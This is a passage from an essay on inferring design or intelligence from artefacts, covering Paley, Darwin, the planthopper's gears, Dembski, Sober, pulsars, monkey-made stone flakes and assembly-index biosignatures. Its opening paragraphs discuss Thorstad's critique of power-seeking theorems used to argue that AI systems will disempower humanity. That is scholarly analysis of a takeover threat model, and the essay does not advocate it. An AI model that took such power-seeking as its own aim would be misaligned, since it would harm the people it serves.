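*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) criticises the use of these theorems to argue that AI systems will disempower humanity. Thorstad points out that something can be useful for a goal without the agent pursuing it. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Aliens might likewise have known how to make superconductors but chosen not to, perhaps because the mining would have damaged something they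 valued. The visitor can allow for this by lowering the probability of a cable given each goal. Lowering it by a factor of ten reduces the evidence by only 3.3 bits. Thorstad's opponents need a much stronger claim than the visitor does, that a wide range of agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree.

He also objects that an agent acts on its own values. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its values would make it do otherwise. This is a good objection to predicting a particular agent's behaviour by counting rearrangements. But the visitor doesn't know which agent made the machine, so they have to average over the possibilities. Turner and colleagues note that some of the rearranged reward functions may be more likely than others. If the visitor weights each one by its probability, the count becomes the sum over goals.

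Thorstad also shows how much the count depends on the way we divide the world into states. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things like counting sheep. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad sympathises with the reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep-filled state and another, but points out that this reply gives up the method of counting states. A goal prior that treated every arrangement of dust on a desk as a separate and equally likely goal would imply that most aliens arrange dust, so the visitor's prior needs some view about which differences agents are likely to care about.

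Turner and colleagues caution that their result covers only agents that act optimally in finite environments they can fully observe, and that the step from keeping options open to accumulating resources is a conjecture. The result is not directly about gears, but they mention some independent evidence that different tasks can share a solution. Artificial networks trained on images reliably learn to detect edges, which suggests that finding edges is useful for many visual tasks.

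### Human likeness, bombs and storms

The sum over goals explains why the machine's resemblance to things humans make could be evidence, even if the visitor was only matching the two, as some of Yudkowsky's readers thought. Humans made gears to transmit force, and aliens with quite different goals may have needed to do the same. A resemblance should count for much less if the object solves no problem. The stem segments of fossil sea lilies, for example, are small ridged discs that look rather like gears but drive nothing. A device that looked like nothing on Earth should still impress the visitor if it carried force smoothly from one end to the other.

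But the visitor can notice only the solutions that a human would understand. One commenter imagined a species with quick minds and little spatial sense, who can catch a ball only by thinking about it. Such a species would take baseball as much better evidence of intelligence than we do. Lane observes that Polynesian outriggers and Viking longships solved similar problems with very different boats, and argues that complex technologies from isolated civilisations should differ even more. Aliens who need to transmit force might use gears only one time in twenty and otherwise use belts, fluids or something we have never heard of. That would reduce the evidence from the gears by 4.3 bits, and a visitor might easily fail to recognise the alternatives. The limits of human knowledge can therefore make the visitor miss alien machines, but they don't give the visitor a reason to see machines where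 there are none.

Another commenter objected that nobody can judge whether a machine is well designed without guessing its function. A bomb, for example, is supposed to fly apart. If the gears were meant to transmit force by flying apart, holding together would be a sign of bad design. The objection is correct about the whole machine, which may, for all the visitor knows, be very poor for its purpose. But the visitor can still infer a maker if enough likely goals call for gears that mesh, and a few goals that call for exploding gears hardly weaken that inference.

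An unexploded bomb would also pass the visitor's test. Its casing has to keep the explosive in place, its timer has to run steadily, and its fuse has to work once, at the right moment. These are all solved sub-problems, and they all require parts that last until then. A visitor who arrived after the explosion would find these solutions much harder to recognise.

The same reader gave a better example of how the inference can go wrong. Aliens who found a pile of human garbage might recognise it as unnatural and conclude that it was a machine with an unknown purpose. They would be right that somebody had made the bottles and ball bearings, but wrong that the pile was a machine. Solved sub-problems in the parts are evidence only that somebody made the parts. We can infer that somebody also designed the whole only if the parts work together, as they do in the alien machine, where current flows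 through the cables and the gears turn.

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, raises a more general doubt in the Wolfram Institute's *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* (2022). He imagines a spacecraft that sends probes into swirling patterns on another planet. The patterns change in response, and soon the exchange is something like a conversation. The spacecraft then returns to Earth, sends a radio signal and gets a reply, perhaps from a mobile phone mast. In both cases a physical process turns one signal into another. Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence holds that almost any process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other. On this view, there is no abstract difference between the swirling patterns and human civilisation, and the weather is as much an alien intelligence as anything we might find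 in space. For Wolfram, something becomes technology when somebody connects it with a purpose.

The two dozen gears turning in a row are remarkable because they do something easy to describe that very few arrangements of the same material would do. In the storm above them, nearly any other swirl would have done just as well for any purpose the visitor can name. The visitor isn't relying on sophisticated computation to tell them apart, since the gears compute almost nothing and the storm may compute a great deal. This matters because, if Wolfram is right, nobody can detect makers by looking for sophisticated computation.

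His point about purposes is stronger. People knew about magnetic rocks before they had any use for magnetism, and later made compasses. A visitor who picked up a naturally magnetic rock would have a way to find north, a problem that travellers with all sorts of destinations might share. Such a rock would be useful for many goals, so its probability given an optimiser may be quite high. It is still poor evidence of a maker, because geology produces magnetic rocks too.

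## Telling intelligence from natural selection and physical processes

An early commenter on Yudkowsky's post about the alien machine warned him that he was close to restating the watchmaker argument for God. Another commenter replied that the argument's premise that living things are highly optimised is right, and its only mistake is the conclusion that God must have optimised them.

The English clergyman William Paley, in *Natural Theology* (1802), imagines finding a stone and then a watch on a heath. He argues that the stone might always have been there, but the watch could not have been, because its parts are shaped and arranged to produce a motion that shows the time. A coiled spring drives a series of toothed wheels. The wheels are brass so that they won't rust, and the cover over the face is glass so that the owner can see the hour. The watch would not work if its parts were shaped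 differently or put in a different order. Paley concludes that it must have had a maker.

Paley allows that the finder of the watch may never have seen anyone make one, and that the maker may belong to another species. The watch may keep bad time, and it may contain parts whose contribution nobody can discover, or even parts that contribute nothing. But the finder understands what the watch as a whole is for, or as Paley puts it, he "knows the utility of the end". Yudkowsky's claim goes further than Paley's because the visitor to the alien planet is in the opposite position, knowing what the gears and cables do but not what the machine does.

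Paley also considers two explanations of the watch that involve no maker, and thinks no sensible person would accept either. One is that the matter on the heath had to be arranged somehow and a watch is one possible arrangement. The other is that the watch results from "the laws of metallic nature". He then applies the argument to living things. Light bends less when it enters an eye from water than when it enters from air, so an eye that works under water needs a rounder lens, and fish have one. Paley asks what more a maker of optical instruments could have done to show that he knew his trade.

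### What Darwin changed

Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) explained how the fish's lens arose without a designer. Fish differ slightly from one another, their offspring inherit some of the differences, and fish that see better leave more offspring. Over enough generations, this produces a lens suited to water, though the process involves no understanding of optics.

An outcome that is extremely improbable in a single step can be easy to reach in several if small improvements are kept. Thirty fair coins tossed together all land heads about once in a billion attempts. But someone who leaves the heads on the table and tosses only the tails again will have 30 heads after about six rounds, on average. This example makes natural selection look more effective than it is, because natural selection has no final pattern to aim at and can keep only what helps at the time.

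To chance and design, Darwin added a third hypothesis that Paley had not considered, natural selection. Eyes are fairly likely under this hypothesis, though they remain as unlikely to arise by chance as before. Natural selection is an optimiser, so we can still infer that some optimiser shaped the eye, but we can no longer infer that a mind did.

Paley came close to the condition that natural selection needs when he asked what the finder should think if the watch contained lathes and files with which it made another watch like itself. He answers that the finder should admire the maker even more. He argues that the first watch no more designed the second than a stream built the mill it drives, and that an endless line of earlier watches would explain the design no better than a single watch. His answer is reasonable if every copy is exact. But if the copies vary and the better ones make more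 copies, the watches can improve without a designer. A visitor who found copying equipment inside the alien machine should therefore take natural selection more seriously as an explanation.

### Gears that nobody designed

Gears can evolve, so the visitor's gears are weaker evidence of a mind than they would be if only minds made gears. *Interacting Gears Synchronize Propulsive Leg Movements in a Jumping Insect* (Burrows and Sutton, 2013) describes an evolved pair in the young of the planthopper *Issus*, a small insect that lives on ivy. Near the body, each hind leg has a curved strip, less than half a millimetre long, with 10 to 12 teeth that mesh with those on the other leg.

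A young planthopper can take off in two thousandths of a second, at up to 3.9 metres a second. If one leg pushed before the other, the insect would spin. Its nerves alone can't prevent this, because a single nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second and the two legs start moving within 30 millionths of a second of each other. In high-speed films, the gear teeth on the insect's legs engaged both when it cocked its legs and when it jumped. When Burrows and Sutton pulled the tendon of the jumping muscle in one leg of a dead insect, the other leg moved too. Sometimes the gears failed to engage at the start of a jump, and a few teeth slipped past each other until one caught and set the second leg moving.

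In *Insect Jumps Powered By Mechanical 'Gears'* (Than, 2013), Burrows says that the planthopper and human engineers converged on a solution to the same problem. Meshing gears solve a sub-problem that arises in natural selection as well as in engineering. If a random pair of toothed parts would mesh one time in a million, as estimated earlier for the alien machine's gears, the planthopper's gears also score 20 bits.

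The planthopper's gears differ from most of ours. Their teeth are lopsided because the gears only need to transmit power in one direction, whereas engineers often use symmetrical teeth, which work in both. National Geographic compares the teeth to shark fins and quotes Sutton as saying that the shape is "not constrained by the machining techniques of the 18th century". The shape wouldn't help the visitor much, because an alien engineer who needed a one-way gear might well choose the same one. A better clue that the gears probably weren't manufactured is that young planthoppers regrow them when they moult, and lose them on becoming adults. Burrows and Sutton suggest that adults lose them because they never moult again and so couldn't replace a broken tooth.

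### Separating a mind from natural selection

Gears are still much more common in machines than in animals. If, for illustration, one machine in three has gears and one evolved body in a thousand does, then finding gears favours a mind over natural selection by about 330 to 1, or 8 bits. The visitor's evidence against geology ran to hundreds of bits. The visitor should therefore be far more confident that an optimiser shaped the machine than that the optimiser was intelligent, and must look for evidence that specifically distinguishes a mind from natural selection.

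Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains suggests that a mind should solve unrelated problems. Natural selection also does this if we count all of life together. Burrows and Sutton mention a beetle with a screw joint in its leg, for example. But natural selection can hardly ever move a solution from one line of descent to another. Grasshoppers can't acquire the planthopper's gears, whereas engineers have put gears in mills, clocks and bicycles. If the visitor found the same gear in machines that otherwise had nothing in common, that would be good evidence that somebody had the general idea of a gear. Bacteria complicate the test a little, because they pass genes between unrelated species.

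A second test looks for designs that no series of small, useful changes could reach. Darwin said that such an organ would disprove his theory. Suppose that a particular mutation occurs once in a billion births, in a population with a billion births a year. A device that needs only that mutation appears in about a year. If it needs two such mutations in the same birth, the wait is about a billion years, and if it needs three, about a billion billion years. Mutations that are useless on their own sometimes persist by luck until the missing one occurs, which shortens these waits. An engineer can avoid the wait by designing all the parts together.

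Showing that no gradual path exists is difficult. In 1996 the biochemist Michael Behe argued that some structures in cells are "irreducibly complex", meaning that they stop working if any part is removed. A stone arch also falls if somebody removes a stone, but masons build arches gradually on a wooden frame that they later take away. Evolving structures can likewise lose parts that were once essential, and old parts can take on new uses. The planthopper's gears have a plausible gradual path. Adults keep their legs in time by friction between the leg joints, so a slightly rougher surface may have helped some ancestor, followed by ridges and then teeth.

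A simpler reason to doubt that natural selection produced the visitor's machine is that it shows no sign of growing or reproducing. Animals could still have made it by instinct, as bees make honeycomb. When another group of readers discussed Yudkowsky's post some years later, one of them imagined alien "bees" that assemble metal gears without understanding them, and expected all their machines to be much alike. A visitor who has found only one machine can't check whether others resemble it. Another reader in that group remarked that life can use metal but doesn't really smelt it, so the visitor could look for smelted metal, although this test relies on what life happens to have done on Earth.

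### Dembski's argument by elimination

The American mathematician and philosopher William Dembski proposed a procedure for detecting design in *The Design Inference* (1998). The first step is to ask whether a law of nature would make an event likely, and the second is to ask whether it could reasonably have happened by chance. If the event is too improbable for either explanation, and also fits a pattern that can be stated without deriving it from the event, Dembski infers design. He calls this combination of improbability and an independent pattern "specified complexity". The procedure tests in sequence the same alternatives that Paley rejected.

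The procedure seems to match what people do in real investigations. Dembski's main example is Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic election official in New Jersey who drew lots to decide which party would come first on the ballot paper. Democrats came first in 40 of 41 draws. The probability of fair draws putting them first at least 40 times is 42/2⁴¹, about one in 52 billion. People suspected him of cheating without a confession or a theory of how he did it.

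In a paper of 2005, Dembski gave a formula for specified complexity:

−log₂(10¹²⁰ × φ(T) × P(T|H))

where P(T|H) is the probability of the pattern T under the chance hypothesis H, and φ(T) is the number of patterns that are at least as easy to describe. The number 10¹²⁰ is an estimate of how many elementary operations the observable universe can have performed, so it allows for every opportunity that chance could have had. Dembski infers design if the total exceeds one bit.

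This severe standard is almost the same as net bits, with about 399 bits deducted for the number of trials. The visitor's row of 24 gears scored about 458 bits when matching teeth were counted. Subtracting 10 bits for the choice of gears from a handbook and 399 for the trials leaves 49. If a natural process could have made all the teeth alike, the gears score only 306 bits before these deductions and fail by more than 100.

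A result that passes this test gives good grounds for rejecting H, as the earlier proof about net bits showed, but not for rejecting a natural process that nobody included in H. For example, salt usually forms cubes, but it can form crystals with twelve diamond-shaped faces when it crystallises from water containing glycine, a simple amino acid found in meteorites. A twelve-sided salt crystal is therefore not the undeniable evidence of intelligence that one commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought it would be. The example still works if the commenter meant a solid with twelve regular pentagons for faces, because no salt crystal can grow with that symmetry.

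Dembski also applied his formula to the flagellum, the rotating tail with which some bacteria swim. He described it as a "bidirectional rotary motor-driven propeller" and allowed for 10²⁰ patterns that are as easy to describe, which subtracts another 66 bits. He meant H to include Darwinian evolution, but he did not calculate the flagellum's probability under H, and the result depends on that probability.

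The biologist Wesley Elsberry and the mathematician Jeffrey Shallit examined Dembski's calculations in *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski's "complex specified information"* (2011). They found that he sometimes estimates probabilities from what he knows about how an event came about, and sometimes treats all possible outcomes as equally likely. In the example of the 30 coins, 30 heads score 30 bits if all arrangements are equally likely. They score about zero if the calculation includes the fact that someone kept the heads and tossed the tails again, because 30 heads were then nearly certain to appear eventually. A play would also lose its score if the calculation included its author. Elsberry and Shallit object that Dembski tends to treat all outcomes as equally likely for things people made, which gives them high scores, but to take the history into account for things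 an evolutionary program made, which removes their scores.

They raise the same difficulty for his claim that no law or deterministic procedure can increase specified complexity. For example, turning over every tail in a row of 30 coins always produces 30 heads. This result appears to have high specified complexity if the calculation treats all rows as equally likely, but none if it accounts for the procedure. They also doubt that a pattern can be objectively independent of an event, because independence depends on what the observer already knows. They suggest measuring how compressible a string is instead, but say that high compressibility is evidence of a simple computational process, which need not involve a mind.

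Dembski gave another answer to evolution in *The Search for a Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2010), which argues that a successful search for a small target must itself be found. Dembski and Marks say that possible searches do no better on average than blind search, so an evolutionary process that succeeds must have had help. Suppose a blind search succeeds with probability p, and that this is also the average over all searches. Then at most a fraction p/q of searches can succeed with probability q or more, since otherwise the average would be higher than p. If p is one in a billion, at most two searches in a billion succeed at least half the time.

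The calculation is correct, but it assumes that nature's searches are a random sample of all conceivable searches. Most conceivable searches follow no pattern. The same is true of most preference orderings, and the visitor had to abandon the assumption that all of those are equally likely. In biology, a slightly altered gene often works nearly as well as the original, which is the kind of regularity that natural selection depends on. One can still ask why the world is regular, but that is a question about the laws of physics, and the flagellum is no longer special evidence on it.

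### Sober's demand for independent assumptions

In *How Not to Detect Design* (1999), a review of Dembski's book, Branden Fitelson, Christopher Stephens and Elliott Sober argue that eliminating the alternatives is not enough to support design. An event that is very improbable without design may be even less probable with it, so the observer has to compare the two probabilities. This requires knowing how likely the event would be if somebody had designed it, which depends on what the designer wanted and could do.

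Caputo's case meets this condition easily. He was a Democrat, he ran the draws, and people know that being first on the ballot helps a candidate. If Republicans had instead come first in 40 of the 41 draws, the result would have been just as improbable and the pattern just as complex, but few people would have concluded that Caputo had cheated for the other side. They would have been more likely to look for faulty equipment or another culprit. The original inference relied on his motives, even though Dembski's formula leaves them out.

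Sober develops the point in later work by asking why we should expect a designer of living things to give fish round lenses. He wants assumptions about the designer that we have reason to believe independently of the claim that somebody designed the eye. Supposing that the designer wanted fish to have exactly the eyes they have would make those eyes certain, but it names the goal after seeing the outcome. Someone who believed in chance could equally suppose a chance process that was bound to produce exactly those eyes. Sober applies the same standard to arguments against design. Stephen Jay Gould had argued that a sensible designer would not have made the panda's clumsy "thumb", an enlarged wrist bone. Sober objects that Gould doesn't know what the designer would have wanted either.

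Dembski's side can reply that archaeologists recognise tools whose use they don't know. Sober answers that archaeologists know a great deal about human beings. This is a fair answer about archaeology, but the visitor has no such knowledge of the aliens. If Sober is right, the visitor has to use a goal prior where the archaeologist uses knowledge of human beings.

A goal prior meets the formal part of his demand, because it gives the machine a definite probability under the hypothesis of an optimiser. It's less clear whether the visitor has independent reasons for that prior. The rule that makes a goal less probable with every bit of its description is a convention, and we have no data on whether aliens' goals follow it. The proof that the rule limits false alarms doesn't show that real agents tend to have simple goals either.

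The visitor has other reasons to give weight to goals that call for gears and cables. Aliens who build things live in the same physical world as we do, and engineers' handbooks listed the problems of working in it before the visitor landed. This seems to me an independent assumption of the kind Sober asks for, though a weak one. A weak assumption is enough, because if the visitor has overestimated the probability that aliens make gears by a factor of a million, the evidence falls by only 20 bits out of nearly 300.

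An all-powerful creator doesn't need to transmit force or save energy, so we have no such reason to expect it to make gears, lenses or anything else. Sober's objection therefore damages Paley's argument much more than Yudkowsky's. The visitor also has better reason to think the proposed makers might exist, because at least one planet has produced a species that builds machines.

### The first pulsar

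Astronomers faced a version of the visitor's problem in 1967. Jocelyn Bell, a research student at Cambridge, noticed an odd signal in the records of a new radio telescope. In November she and her supervisor, Antony Hewish, found that it consisted of pulses 1.337 seconds apart. The interval was constant to better than one part in ten million. Nobody knew of a star that could do this, and the group half-jokingly labelled the source LGM-1, for "little green men".

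The evidence that the pulses were regular rather than random was overwhelming. Suppose that each pulse arrives when the observer expects it, within a window one-thousandth as long as the interval between pulses. Describing each arrival time then takes about 10 fewer bits than it would for a source that pulses at random times. An hour's recording has about 2,700 pulses, so this saves about 27,000 bits, minus the few dozen needed to state the interval.

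The group tested whether the pulses came from a transmitter. If it were on a planet orbiting a star, the planet's motion would alternately shorten and lengthen the intervals between pulses. Hewish found only the effect of the Earth's own motion. In December, Bell found a second source in a different part of the sky, with pulses about 1.2 seconds apart. She thought it unlikely that two civilisations would choose the same odd way of signalling to the same planet at the same time. When the group published the discovery in February 1968, they suggested that the pulses came from a vibrating white dwarf or neutron star, two kinds of very dense dead star. Later that year, Thomas Gold argued that the pulses came from a spinning neutron star that swept a beam past the Earth like a lighthouse. He predicted that such stars would gradually slow down, and observers soon found one that was slowing.

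The mistake lay in the baseline, which did not include spinning neutron stars. Once they were added, regular pulses became the expected result. It was hard to say why anybody would broadcast pulses that carried no message, but a clearer idea of the aliens' motives would not have corrected the mistake. A defender of Dembski could point out that his procedure asks about laws first and that monotonous repetition is typical of laws. This is a good reason to be more impressed by a list of prime numbers than by a steady beat, but nobody in 1967 could have named the law behind the pulses.

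### Stone flakes made by monkeys

Archaeologists recognise early stone tools partly by how the stone broke. Striking a suitable stone near its edge with another stone breaks off a sharp flake with a smoothly curved surface, known as a conchoidal fracture. A collection of such flakes, together with the stones they came from, had seemed a reliable sign that an early human relative wanted a cutting edge.

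*Wild monkeys flake stone tools* (2016), by Tomos Proffitt and his colleagues, describes an exception in Brazil. Capuchin monkeys in the Serra da Capivara National Park hammer quartzite cobbles against stones embedded in a cliff, then lick or sniff the crushed surface. Nobody is sure why, but they may be after minerals or lichen. The researchers collected 111 pieces of stone, some just after the monkeys had dropped them and others from the surface or an excavation. About half of the flakes had conchoidal fractures. Some stones had lost several flakes in succession, as stones do when people make tools from them. The monkeys sometimes used a flake to hammer another stone, but nobody saw them cut or scrape anything with a sharp edge.

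Anyone who concluded from the flakes that an animal had struck the stones on purpose would have been right, because falling rocks rarely produce so many similar breaks in one place. But they would have been wrong to conclude that the animal wanted sharp flakes. The monkeys made the flakes as a by-product of something else, as carpenters make sawdust. A visitor who judged the flakes as cutting tools would give them a high score for solving a problem that the monkeys were not trying to solve.

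The discovery doesn't cast doubt on all early tools. Human ancestors left flakes beside bones with cut marks, carried good stone over long distances, and turned their stones to get more flakes from them, which suggests that they wanted the edges. Researchers have since found that macaques in Thailand also make flakes by accident while cracking nuts. Archaeologists trying to identify early humans now need to compare the flakes they find with flakes made by monkeys.

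### A sign of life that ignores function

The assembly index is an attempt to avoid guessing goals. It is the smallest number of joins needed to build an object if anything already built can be reused. The word BANANA, for example, takes four: join N and A, join two copies of NA, join B and A, and join BA to NANA. A word with six different letters takes five. For molecules, the pieces are chemical bonds.

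Marshall, Mathis and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*, propose that only living things, or technology, can make many identical copies of a molecule with a high assembly index. They simulated random assembly with three million branching trees of possible steps to estimate how often such molecules form by chance. In their model, a particular molecule with an index between 15 and 20 forms by chance about once in 10²³ molecules (a probability equivalent to about 76 bits), which is roughly the number of molecules in a spoonful of water.

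As with the matching boulders, the evidence is that there are many copies. One complicated molecule proves nothing, because a random process has to produce something, but ten thousand copies of it need an explanation, whatever the molecule is for. *Assembly Spaces* (2026) states that the kind of instrument Marshall and colleagues used needs more than 10,000 copies to detect a molecule.

This instrument is a tandem mass spectrometer, which weighs molecules, breaks them and weighs the fragments. Marshall and colleagues tested over a hundred known molecules and found that those with a higher index broke into more kinds of fragment, with a correlation of 0.89. They then estimated the index for mixtures including bacteria, yeast, beer, whisky, quartz, coal and the products of experiments on the origin of life. They tested some samples blind, including a piece of the Murchison meteorite. Only samples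 from living things gave values above about 15. Bay sediment and some of the whisky gave lower values, so a low value doesn't show that life had no part in a sample.

Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024), in *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, looked for exceptions among minerals by calculating the molecular assembly index of clusters of atoms that are thought to form in water before they join a growing crystal. The threshold of 15 was based on the simpler "split-branch" method, which tends to give a higher number than the exact method.

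| Molecule or cluster | Split-branch index | Exact index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tryptophan, an amino acid | 12 | 11 |
| Cluster in tourmaline | 14 | 11 |
| Cluster in vanarsite | 16 | 11 |
| Cluster in paddlewheelite | 17 | 13 |
| Cluster in ewingite | 20 | 18 |
| Cluster in ilmajokite | 21 | 18 |

Hazen and colleagues estimate that a threshold of 15 on the first scale would be 13 or 14 on the exact one. The last two clusters are well above the threshold on either scale. The method of counting also matters for ordinary molecules, since *Challenge-Based Funding to Spark Origins Breakthroughs* (2025) gives tryptophan an index of 14 and lists it among the most complex molecules known to form without life.

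Walker, Mathis and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally measured assembly indices are required to determine the threshold for life*, replied that the threshold came from measurements of organic molecules, whereas Hazen's values are calculations for a different class of object. They expect each class to have its own threshold. They also doubt that anyone could count identical copies of these clusters, because the clusters keep combining with other particles in solution. Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to 'Experimental measurement of assembly indices'*, answered that the bonds in the clusters are largely covalent, as in organic molecules. They also pointed out that the minerals form crystals up to a millimetre across, which suggests at least a billion copies in one place. They added that if the theory covers only organic molecules, it can't be the sole test for an unknown kind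 of life.

I think Hazen's group has the stronger argument for an unknown planet, because a visitor may not know in advance which class of chemistry to base the threshold on. But their results also support the general idea, since none of their mineral clusters reaches 25 and some biological molecules exceed 30.

The threshold also depends on the amount of material. *The Physics of Causation* (2026) estimates it at about 20 for 10²³ molecules, 44 for a planet's worth and 71 for the observable universe. Dembski allows for the number of trials in the same way with his figure of 10¹²⁰. A molecule with an index of 30 would be very surprising in a test tube that had never contained life, but less so if it were the only one on a whole planet.

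Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues (2024) raise a different criticism in *On the salient limitations of the methods of assembly theory*. They argue that the index is not new, because it only counts repeated parts, as ordinary file compression does. In data from 18 of the original samples, the index had a correlation of 0.9 with run-length encoding, a simple method that replaces a row of identical symbols with one symbol and a number. They report that such methods separate living from non-living samples at least as well as the index does. They also warn that a natural catalyst might favour one complicated molecule and make many copies of it, causing a false positive. The random trees of Marshall and colleagues allow some steps to be far more likely than others, but they don't represent any real catalyst or place.

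The newest work makes the index easier to measure. In *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a program to estimate the index from the simpler spectra that planned missions to Titan and Europa would record. On molecules the program had not seen, the mean squared relative error was 0.04, compared with 0.12 for the best simple formula. That suggests a typical error of about 20%, or three steps for a molecule at the threshold of about 15. The program tends to underestimate high values, which makes false alarms less likely, but changing the instrument's settings could double the error. The study does not settle where the threshold lies, and still takes its value from the experiments of 2021.

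They also answer part of the objection that any measure of complexity would work. Benzo(j)fluoranthene, a molecule found in meteorites, scores about 1,000 on an older scale called the Bertz index. That score is typical of molecules with an assembly index of 15, but benzo(j)fluoranthene's assembly index is only 6 because it consists of repeated rings. The comparison doesn't include the compression methods that Uthamacumaran and colleagues used, so it doesn't refute their main result.

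The weak point of the assembly index is that its users must know what chemistry can produce without life. They can't be wrong about a molecule's purpose, because they don't need to know what it does. But the threshold for attributing a molecule to life depends on the chemistry, and *Metrology of Complexity* (2026) describes it as an empirical value for the organic chemistry in water that the researchers studied. *Proto-Biosignatures and Planetary Geochemical Metabolism* argues that a complex molecule can't be interpreted without its geological setting. *Mars sample return campaign*, a plan for handling rocks brought back from Mars, would begin by comparing them with an "abiotic baseline", the chemistry expected there without life.

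Even a perfect threshold would not tell the visitor whether the makers were intelligent, because yeast passes the test as well as a chemist does. Rutter and colleagues suggest that some molecules might be signs of technology. They compared a database of about 527,000 natural products with a general database of nearly 100 million compounds, many of them synthetic, and looked for molecules with the highest index possible for their number of bonds. The largest such molecule had 14 bonds in the natural products database and 24 in the general one. Chemists may well make irregular molecules that life doesn't, but the general database is almost 200 times as large, so it would be expected to contain more extreme cases even if chemists and living things worked in the same way.
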